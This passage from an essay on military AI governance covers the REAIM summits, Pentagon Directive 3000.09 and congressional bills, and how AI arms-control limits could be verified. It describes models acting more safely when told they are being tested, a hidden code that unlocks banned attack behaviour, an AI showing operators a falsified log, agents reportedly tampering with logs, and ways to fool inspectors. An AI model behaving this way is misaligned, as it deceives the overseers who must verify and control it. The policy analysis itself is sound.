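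A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produces voluntary principles. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. The Netherlands also launched an expert commission there. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025), written for that commission, discusses human control. About 60 countries endorsed a longer document at the Seoul summit in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. Russia has signed none of the three documents.

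### American rules

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase about judgment has never had a clear definition.

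The directive is also easy to change. On 5 June 2026 Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to produce an updated directive within 90 days. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, has tried to write the 2023 protections into law (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

Sen. Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June. The Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act would require human judgment and accountability when the armed forces develop, test and use autonomous weapons. The Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act would make the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills of its troops, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*. Officers who have always worked with Maven may not know how to work without it,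 just as grid technicians may not know how to run a substation by hand if they have never done it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of Kelly's first bill into its draft of the annual defence act, which it approved 18 to 9. (Kelly voted against the whole draft, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the Iran war.) Under the draft, people would have to be able to supervise a covered system, stop it and take manual control. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The committee also urges the Pentagon in the draft to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

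The waiver board that Hegseth created in January 2026 could set aside the reviews that the directive requires, but it could not do so if a law required them. In June the draft law still had to pass both houses of Congress. The Pentagon's independent testing office, which would check the systems under realistic conditions, also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Congress has so far passed a statement of policy on the use of AI in nuclear decisions but has not banned it. The defence act for 2025 says that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Senate draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

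Some of the rival bills have large gaps. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours military restraint, notes that Gillibrand's limits would not apply to semi-autonomous systems or those used for defence. It quotes critics who fear that such exceptions could make the bills ineffective. A battery that automatically fires back at whoever launched a missile could count as defensive, although it is one of the systems most likely to widen a war.

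Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a new review whenever a weapon's AI changes significantly, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. This would be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's demand that the Pentagon be able to deploy new models within 30 days of release. If four suppliers each released a new model every two months, one weapon that could use any of them might need 24 reviews a year.

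### Counting missiles and inspecting software

The 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount how experts built a radiation detector to distinguish them. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off neutrons in different patterns. Inspectors could therefore identify a missile without opening it or learning how its warheads worked.

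Checks like this don't have to be complete. Suppose a country has 100 missile shelters and hides banned missiles in 20 of them. Inspectors who choose ten shelters at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one missile. The country can't move 20 missiles overnight without some risk that a satellite will detect the move.

Suppose the treaty bans software that attacks without human approval. The country hides that ability behind an eight-character code of letters and digits, and the software complies with the ban until someone enters the code. There are about 2.8 trillion possible codes, so inspectors who tried a million would have roughly a one-in-three-million chance of finding the right one. They might find the code by reading hand-written software, but not by reading the numbers in an AI model. Fujimoto and Benz write that research into the inner workings of models has not yet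 produced evidence that all experts would accept.

AI has also been compared with biological weapons, which a 1972 convention bans without any formal system of inspection. Decades of negotiation failed to produce one, partly because the same laboratories can make vaccines and weapons, and because many companies and countries have the necessary skills. Military AI has the same problems, and copying a model takes seconds and leaves nothing for inspectors to find.

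### How to beat the inspectors

Governments could run their military AI through agreed scenarios, perhaps with each other's experts in the room, and exchange the results to show that it requests approval before attacking. The simplest way to cheat would be to test one model and field another. To detect this, inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short number calculated from the whole file that changes if the file is altered, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model on a real command system. They would need access to that system and a computer that both sides trusted to calculate the number. A monthly update to the model would make the recorded fingerprint useless, and the comparison wouldn't reveal changes to the model's instructions or permissions.

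Even if nobody cheats, a model can behave more safely in a test than in use. In Chupilkin's experiment, described earlier, models were much less likely to start a war when told they were taking a safety test. Honest testing can also expose military weaknesses. If American officers let Chinese experts test a model that recognises missile trucks, the Chinese would learn which camouflage hides the trucks from it.

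Logs of human approval look more promising, because they would record the human decisions that the promises are about. A useful log would show who approved an attack, when, and what information that person had seen. If it showed that one officer had approved 300 strikes in an hour, or one every 12 seconds, nobody reading it would believe that the officer had checked each target. But someone falsifying the log could divide the approvals among 20 invented officers, so that each approval appeared to take four minutes. Software could also approve every strike in a real officer's name.

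To make later forgery detectable, each log entry can include a fingerprint of the one before it, and the army can give its rival the latest fingerprint every evening. The rival learns nothing about the targets, but if the army later rewrites an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. This can't show that the original entry was true. Fujimoto and Benz describe a worse hypothetical case, in which the AI itself shows its operators a log of perfectly followed procedures while its actual reasoning leads towards a pre-emptive strike. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs in July 2026, so this isn't far-fetched. Separate hardware should therefore keep the log.

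No army will show an enemy its targeting records during a war, so logs are better suited to oversight at home. Congress could compare the logs with officers' testimony and work rosters. Logs might also help between rivals after an accidental attack, if the government responsible wants to prove that nobody ordered it and is willing to open some of its records.

Agreed bans on attacking infrastructure or NC3 are easier to check in one respect, because the victim will usually notice a blackout. A state that breaks one would do best to hide its role. It could route the attack through another country, pay criminals to carry it out, or leave traces of another country's language. It could also gain hidden access to these systems in peacetime and, if caught, call it ordinary espionage. A ban on gaining such access would be clearer, but governments that want to keep spying are unlikely to accept one.

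The ban would be harder to check if it covered only attacks that AI starts by itself, as Sisson's proposal does. A blackout looks the same to the victim whether a person or an AI agent gave the order. The accused government would say that a human decided, and the only proof would be its own logs. A ban on all attacks against NC3 would avoid this problem, but armed forces would have to give up an option that some of them value.

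Experience with such bans is discouraging. On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly asked states to follow voluntary cyber norms, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

### Could AI researchers do better?

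Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory that also researches nuclear monitoring, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in solving these problems, because diplomats can't verify a dangerous ability that nobody has defined and only people who build models can say what an inspector should measure. Their precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss nuclear weapons.

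One of their suggestions is to monitor computing power, which leaves physical signs because large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat. Fujimoto and Benz would monitor only military AI, where they think computing power may indicate danger more reliably than it does elsewhere. They present this as a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. A model that recognises missile trucks can be small enough to run on a drone. Armies also use civilian models, as the Pentagon did with Claude, and then most of the computing happens in a company's data centre, outside the proposed monitoring.

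Inspectors could check whether a model has a cable to a missile launcher without predicting what the model will recommend. For example, they could look for a physical switch that only a person can close. The claim that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if armies deployed today's models therefore goes too far. Such checks would be closer to counting missiles than to predicting a model's behavior, though the owner could add a second cable after the inspectors left. Researchers could design these checks, but they can't make a government let inspectors in.

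### Who pays for restraint?

The usual objection to all these limits is that they disadvantage the side that keeps them. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, accepts part of this objection. It argues that Western rules on human control are strategically defensible only under certain conditions, and calls for commitments that countries can verify.

How much verification a limit needs depends on what it costs. Suppose that keeping a limit costs a country c if its rival cheats and gains it g if the rival keeps the limit too. If the country thinks the chance that its rival will comply is q, it should keep the limit when

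q > c / (c + g).

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons costs a country with well-hidden submarines almost nothing, since it can retaliate anyway. With c at 1 and g at 19, the ban is worthwhile even if there is only a 5% chance that the rival complies. A rule that a person must approve every action by software that defends a military network is far more expensive, because an intruder can do great damage while an officer reads an alert. With c at 30 and g at 10, the country would need to be at least 75% sure of its rival. (The values are invented.)

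The objection is therefore a strong argument against a general rule that people must approve everything, but not against the nuclear promise. It also depends on a rival gaining by cheating. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country may have good reason to insist that its enemy keep people in control, because that country would be one of the first victims if the enemy's AI went wrong.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that there is more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than on many other subjects, even though older nuclear diplomacy is struggling. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement the same year.

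The US Army is considering fewer limits on the AI agents that defend its networks. After an exercise with 14 technology companies about a war in the Pacific, it began work on a "risk continuum", a policy for when to give cyber agents more freedom. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, asked in Breaking Defense (2026), "Should the degree of human involvement vary based on the situation we're in?" If so, the agents would have the most freedom in wartime, when a rival is also most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.
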